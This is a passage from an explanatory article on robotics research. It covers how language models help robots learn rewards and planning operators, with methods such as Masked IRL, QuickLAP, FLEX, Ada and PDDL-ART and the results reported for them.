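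### Treating the mask as advice

Andreea Bobu, an author of both PLGA and ALGAE, has since worked on several successors at MIT. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, return to the question of what to do when an LM selects the wrong features. Their robot arm hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. From an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number $j$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). LGA would delete the irrelevant ones. Masked IRL leaves them in and adds a penalty to the training loss:

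$$\mathcal{L}_{mask} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\bigr|\right]$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the scene $s$ with random noise added to number $j$, and $r$ is the reward. If number $j$ is supposedly irrelevant, changing it should not change the reward, and the penalty grows if the reward does change. Strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty.

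Deletion and the penalty both beat a method without masks when the masks were perfect. When the masks came from GPT-4o, the penalty still worked but deletion did badly, particularly with more demonstrations. The method without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the penalty.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how good the LM's masks were.

| Instruction | Share of selected numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered that were selected |
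|---|---|---|
| Clear ("stay away from the laptop") | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous ("stay away" or "laptop") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by an LM | 0.71 | 0.88 |

When the instructions were clear, the language model kept about a fifth of the unnecessary numbers but dropped nothing important. It missed about a tenth of what mattered when the instructions were ambiguous.

GPT-5 clarified instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. If the arm had swerved around the table, GPT-5 changed "stay away" to "stay away from the table". The clarified instruction was right 76.4% of the time. Language therefore indicates what is relevant, while behaviour determines the reward and helps to interpret the language. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the movements selected by the learned reward and the best available ones was 44.8%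 smaller than for the method without masks.

### Combining a push with a sentence

In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) let a person correct a robot while it is moving, for example by turning the steering wheel of a simulated car and saying "stay away from the cones". The features are fixed in advance, and the system updates the weight of each feature $i$ after every correction:

$$\theta_i^{new} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}\,\Delta\Phi_i + \frac{1}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}\,\mu_i$$

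$\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the physical correction changed the feature, and $\mu_i$ is the change in weight that an LM infers from the sentence. $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the LM is confident. A larger $\Lambda_i$ keeps the weight closer to its old value, and $\Lambda_i$ is large for features that the LM rates as irrelevant to the sentence. With $\Lambda_i = 1$ and a clear sentence ($\sigma_i^2 = 0.1$), the physical correction is multiplied by 0.09 and the sentence by 0.91. With a vague sentence ($\sigma_i^2 = 10$), the two multipliers swap.

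Both signals are necessary because a push affects several features at once. Steering away from a cone may also take the car out of its lane and towards a puddle, and the sentence shows which of these the driver meant. On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned weights to 0.08, from 0.59 with steering alone. Abi Nader and colleagues report an overall reduction of more than 70%, though it was 56% for a simulated robot arm.

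In these simulations, a language-only version that ignored the push when updating the weights did about as well as QuickLAP, though its LM still received a description of what the push had changed. When 15 non-experts drove the simulated car, however, QuickLAP had significantly lower error than either the language-only version (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040). Participants preferred QuickLAP to both, but did not find it significantly easier to use than steering alone. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

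### Editing the list

ALGAE only adds features. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), called FLEX, can also broaden or remove them. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", an LM adds distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. FLEX uses language only to choose the features and sets their weights from demonstrations, so it ignores "even further" if the user says "stay even further away from the laptop".

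FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven simulated navigation scenarios. ALGAE scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when a feature was too narrow and 0.69 when all three kinds of edit were needed. The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so it was bound to have some advantage. When tested separately, the operations gave the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials for adding a feature, 5.7% for broadening one and 3.8% for removing one.

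In one study, 12 participants each gave a simulated arm five corrections in a row. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers, rather than the participants, chose the preference for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the movement to aim for. QuickLAP's participants also taught a behaviour they had been shown. Both studies test whether people can communicate a given preference, so neither shows how well the methods handle a preference the researchers didn't anticipate.

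This matters most when the LM broadens a category. In the study, the LM was right to broaden "laptop" to "electronics" because that was the intended answer. But a person who is worried about one expensive laptop and doesn't mind the robot passing a calculator would find it oddly cautious. The FLEX researchers say the method handles widely held preferences easily but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones".

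### Asking about what never came up

A demonstration may also reveal nothing about a feature. If the laptop was always at the far end of the table, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about it or never had a reason to avoid it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) introduces ASQ, a method that uses how much each feature varies across the demonstrations to identify the ones in doubt. The robot then names one of these features and asks for a few demonstrations that focus on it. In a study with a physical robot, explanations that named the feature led to more accurate rewards than other explanations did.

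*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about which movement a person prefers, with an explanation of the relevant feature. The user study showed the movements in simulation because a real robot can't safely perform arbitrary movements, and filtering out the unsafe ones would leave only acceptable behaviour to choose from.

People don't want to answer a question about every object in the room, so ASQ can use an LM to filter out features that are probably irrelevant to the task. But the filter might remove a feature that matters to someone with an unusual preference, and the robot would then never ask about it.

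## How does Ada build a library of actions, and how well does it plan?

The Ada paper has two titles. Wong, Mao and colleagues (2024) published it at ICLR as *Learning Grounded Action Abstractions from Language*, but the December 2023 preprint was titled *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance*. The published PDF still has the old title on its first page.

Ada starts with a list of predicates, a simulator, and a set of tasks described in ordinary language. On each pass through the tasks, a language model proposes new operators, a planner attempts the unsolved tasks with them, and a filter keeps the operators that worked.

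### From a hot egg to an operator

Suppose the task is "bring a hot egg to the table". Ada prompts the LM with this instruction and a list of the objects in the scene and their properties, and the LM generates a sequence of steps. The steps include picking up the egg and *heat-object*, applied to the microwave and the egg. The library already has an operator for picking things up but none called *heat-object*, so Ada extracts that name and prompts the LM to define it.

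The second prompt contains the undefined name, how the LM used it, all the predicates and some finished operators as examples. The LM then writes the operator's definition in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation for planning problems. One library that Ada learned contains the heating operator described earlier, named *MicrowaveObject_0*, which lets a robot that is at a microwave and holding an object make that object hot.

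The definition omits opening the door and switching on the microwave because a low-level search works out those steps. It also omits the fact that a heated egg is no longer cold, so after heating a cold egg, the planner would treat it as both hot and cold. ALFRED's engineers defined heating the same way, if Wong and colleagues are right that the learned operator has the same conditions and effects as the hand-written one.

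GPT-3.5, the LM in the main experiments, often wrote invalid operator definitions, such as ones that used nonexistent predicates. Ada deletes the invalid parts and discards the operator if no valid effect remains. This often removes a condition that the action needs, and Ada relies on the later filter to catch these errors.

### Finding a plan and carrying it out

The LM also translates the instruction into logic. In simplified notation, the goal is

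$$\exists e, t:\; egg(e) \wedge table(t) \wedge hot(e) \wedge on(e,t)$$

which means that there is an egg and a table such that the egg is hot and on the table. Fast Downward, an established symbolic planner, then looks for a sequence of operators that makes this true. Ada could have used the LM's own draft as the plan, but Wong and colleagues found that less accurate and less efficient.

For each operator in the plan, the low-level search examines up to 1,000 possibilities in the Minecraft experiments and 50 in ALFRED, where the simulator is slow. Ada also stores action sequences that worked before, with variables in place of the particular objects, so it can try the sequence that heated an egg when it has to heat a potato. If no stored sequence works, it tries all short sequences, then longer ones, until it reaches the search limit.

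If any step fails, Ada abandons the plan. If they all succeed, Ada executes the whole sequence, and the simulator reports whether the result meets the task's true goal, which Ada can't inspect directly.

### Keeping the operators that work

For every proposed operator, Ada counts how often it appeared in a plan ($b$) and how often the low-level search achieved its effect ($s$). It keeps the operator if

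$$b > \tau_b \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s}{b} > \tau_r$$

where $\tau_b$ and $\tau_r$ are thresholds that the researchers choose. The numbers below are invented, with $\tau_b = 5$ and $\tau_r = 0.5$.

| Proposed operator | $b$ | $s$ | $s/b$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an object in a microwave | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | Keep |
| Clean an object with a towel | 10 | 0 | 0 | Reject, because it fails |
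| Slice an object with a butter knife | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Reject, because it has too few uses |

The filter actually rejected the towel proposal, because ALFRED counts an object as clean only if the robot has washed it in a sink, even though wiping it with a towel is a reasonable way to clean it. The filter also rejected redundant operators and operators with missing conditions. If an operator didn't require the robot to be at the microwave, for example, the low-level search would have to get the robot there as well as heat the egg, and might run out of budget. The search budget therefore helps determine how much a single high-level action can cover.

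An operator gets credit for achieving its own effect, even if the LM gets the task wrong. For example, if the LM sends a hot egg to the wrong table, the heating step still counts as a success.

The filter is worse at catching unnecessary conditions, because an operator that has them can still work every time. One of the Minecraft libraries has two operators for harvesting beetroot, one that requires the agent to hold a tool of any kind and one that requires no tool. This duplication is probably harmless, but a similar problem caused some failures in ALFRED, where either of two kinds of knife can slice food and Ada sometimes learned an operator for only one.

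Ada's program scores and filters the best plans automatically, although MIT News wrote that "a human operator" does this. The mistake may come from misreading the planning term "operator".

### Results with GPT-3.5

Mini Minecraft is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent mines resources and crafts objects from them. The agent can have more than 2,000 possible actions at a single step, and the longest task takes 26 high-level steps. The household experiment used 223 ALFRED tasks. The researchers started with 250 and removed those whose instructions did not mention the target object or the required skill.

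They compared Ada with their own versions of three earlier approaches, LLM+P, SayCan and Voyager. The first uses the LM to translate the goal, then searches for low-level actions that reach it. The second uses the LM to predict a sequence of subgoals. The third uses the LM to write a library of Python functions and select which ones to call. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | Mining | Crafting | Compositional | ALFRED |
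|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal translation and low-level search | 31% | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Subgoal prediction | 33% | 36% | 6% | 2% |
| Python functions | 15% | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| Ada | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

The compositional tasks are the best test of whether the library is reusable. The agent started with raw resources, an axe, and a pickaxe, and could use only the operators it had learned from the mining and crafting tasks. The other scores, including the 79% on ALFRED, are for tasks that Ada had already practised on in two passes.

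Wong and colleagues report that Ada averaged 100% in Minecraft, with standard deviations of 7.5 points for crafting and 4.1 for the compositional tasks. Runs that average 100% can't vary, so either the means or the deviations must be wrong, although the text says that Ada solved every task.

### Why the other methods failed

Searching directly for the goal works when the goal is only a few actions away. Ada's search budget applies to each step, so a ten-step plan gets ten times as much search as a single goal, but this extra search probably wasn't the main reason for Ada's lead. With ten options at every step, ten times the budget lets a direct search look only one action further ahead.

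The LM that predicted subgoals often got the general approach right but put the steps in the wrong order or chose the wrong objects. In ALFRED, it failed to track whether an object was still inside an appliance or whether the robot's only gripper was already holding a tool. Such errors accumulate, so if an LM independently got each step right 90% of the time, it would complete a 26-step plan only about 6% of the time. On ALFRED, using the LM's subgoals worked much worse than using none.

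The Python method also relied on the LM to plan, and it accumulated hundreds of functions for the LM to choose from. Each function had to specify environment details that Ada leaves to its low-level search. Voyager keeps any function that works, whereas Ada is designed to build a small library that a planner can search quickly.

Mistranslated goals may account for about 8 of the 21 percentage points that Ada lost on ALFRED, since the correct goal was among the LM's four guesses 92% of the time. The people who wrote the instructions sometimes said "table" in a house with several kinds of table, or "cabbage" when they meant lettuce. Ada also failed when its movements weren't precise enough, for example when putting a tall bottle on a shelf.

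### GPT-4 and the press figures

Wong and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using GPT-4. On the compositional Minecraft tasks, Ada scored 100% and the Python method 11%. On ALFRED, Ada scored 70%, lower than with GPT-3.5, while the Python method, which depended on the LM to plan, improved from 2% to 11%. The researchers note that the overall trend stayed the same, but don't explain Ada's drop on ALFRED.

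MIT News probably took its "59 and 89 percent" improvement in accuracy from these figures, but the differences are in percentage points. Ada solved more than six times as many ALFRED tasks as the Python method and about nine times as many compositional ones. *Popular Mechanics*, in a passage reproduced by MIT News, reported the two figures as a range of "59 to 89 percent".

### Language models are better planners now

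Wong and colleagues described the LM as "not a consistent or accurate planner". This was fair for the models they tested, but it is no longer true of newer ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition and checked the answers with validation software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the strongest classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners.

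*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites valid plans of up to 1,194 steps from Corrêa and colleagues, far longer than any in Ada's experiments. It also notes that counting solved tasks can hide how good the plans are. A robot that takes three times as many steps as it needs is still counted as solving the task.

The LMs did worse when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones, although Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive. Unlike classical planners, LMs evidently use the meaning of the names. LILO's LM similarly did better with named functions than with numbered ones.

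Whether an LM benefits from a separate planner now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests LMs both planning directly and as part of a system that first describes the problem in PDDL. On four sets of tasks from the PlanBench benchmark, the system raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, reaching 100% on three of the four sets. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% either way.

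Planning competition tasks come with the operators already written, so success on them doesn't remove the need for something like Ada. They also don't involve controlling a robot. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, tested a system called BISON on simulated robot tasks. BISON learns symbolic rules for choosing high-level actions and a small neural network for carrying them out. It solved longer tasks with more objects than VLA models could. On problems without robot control, its rules handled 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute. Like Ada, BISON is given its predicates, but it is also given its high-level actions.

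### What Ada was given

Ada had considerable help in learning its operators. The researchers gave it the predicates and a perfect way to tell which were true, so it never had to infer from an image whether an egg was hot. They also supplied operators for picking things up and putting them down, and an action that moved the agent straight to a chosen location. The prompts for translating goals included correct translations for a tenth of the training tasks.

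The scoring was also generous, because a task counted as solved if any of the LM's four guesses at the goal led to success. If someone asked for a cabbage but meant a lettuce, Ada could try both, and the simulator would show which was right. A household robot would have to choose an interpretation or ask. Ada depends on a simulator that already contains the correct goal, while ALGAE can at least compare its behaviour with a person's demonstration.

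Ada's supplied predicates limit it more than its use of a general-purpose LM, which MIT News described as the system's key limitation. The LM could define "clean" only in terms that an engineer had already chosen, and the GPT-4 results give little reason to think that a stronger LM would have helped much.

### Learning the predicates as well

Several later systems invent their own predicates. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which shares co-author Joshua Tenenbaum with Ada, combines neural networks with symbolic logic to define predicates while the agent interacts with its environment. In five simulated robot domains, it needed less experience than the alternatives and did better on unfamiliar tasks. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses pretrained vision-language models to evaluate predicates directly from images, then learns an operator for each skill the robot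 already has.

An LM can propose many predicates that sound sensible but don't help with planning. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest candidates, then selects the set that scores best for planning. A set scores well if it lets the planner find, with little computation, plans that resemble successful demonstrations. This extends Ada's principle from actions to the vocabulary that describes them. The researchers did simplify the problem of perceiving the scene.

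*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, a system that uses demonstrations to correct the LM's proposals. To learn a predicate for a toy being in a box, UniPred has the LM propose which actions would make it true or false, such as putting the toy in or taking it out. UniPred labels the demonstrations according to this proposal and trains a neural network to reproduce the labels. If the proposal doesn't match the demonstrations, the training loss stays high, and UniPred prompts the LM for another proposal.

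UniPred can also combine predicates, so that the robot wipes a table only when no toys are left on it. Wang and colleagues report that UniPred succeeded two to four times as often as methods that rely on a pretrained model's proposals. It also learned three to four times faster than methods that used only demonstrations. People still supply the robot's basic skills and the predicates for goals and for properties that never change.

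*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) starts with even less symbolic information. It receives one demonstration, a description of the task, a list of the relevant objects and the names of the available actions. A vision-language model then writes the predicates, operators, starting state and goal.

One of their tasks shows why inventing predicates can be difficult. A robot has to unscrew an engine's oil cap, pour in oil and screw the cap back on. The cap is fastened before and after, so if the goal is only "the cap is fastened", the planner returns an empty plan. The model needs to invent a predicate for something the final image doesn't show, such as whether the robot has opened the cap at least once.

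To catch such mistakes, PDDL-ART checks whether the PDDL is valid, whether a non-empty plan exists, and whether the starting state matches the first image. It then runs the plan and compares the predicates before and after each action with the corresponding moments in the demonstration. The model can correct any errors these checks find.

With GPT-5.5, the system produced plans that matched the demonstrated task in 56 of 60 trials (93.3%). When GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step and planned directly, its plans matched in 47 trials (78.3%). Without the corrections, PDDL-ART's plans matched in only 33, so writing PDDL improved on direct planning only when the PDDL was checked and corrected.

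PDDL-ART's largest advantage over direct planning was in changing an oil filter, which takes only nine steps. It succeeded eight times out of ten, and direct planning three. On the longest task, a 37-step cooking preparation, PDDL-ART succeeded nine times and direct planning eight, so the advantage didn't simply grow with the length of the plan.

Kamale and Berenson acknowledge that the model can also misjudge a predicate and introduce errors into a correct description. Unlike Ada, PDDL-ART doesn't yet build a library that the robot can reuse, because each description covers only the demonstrated task.
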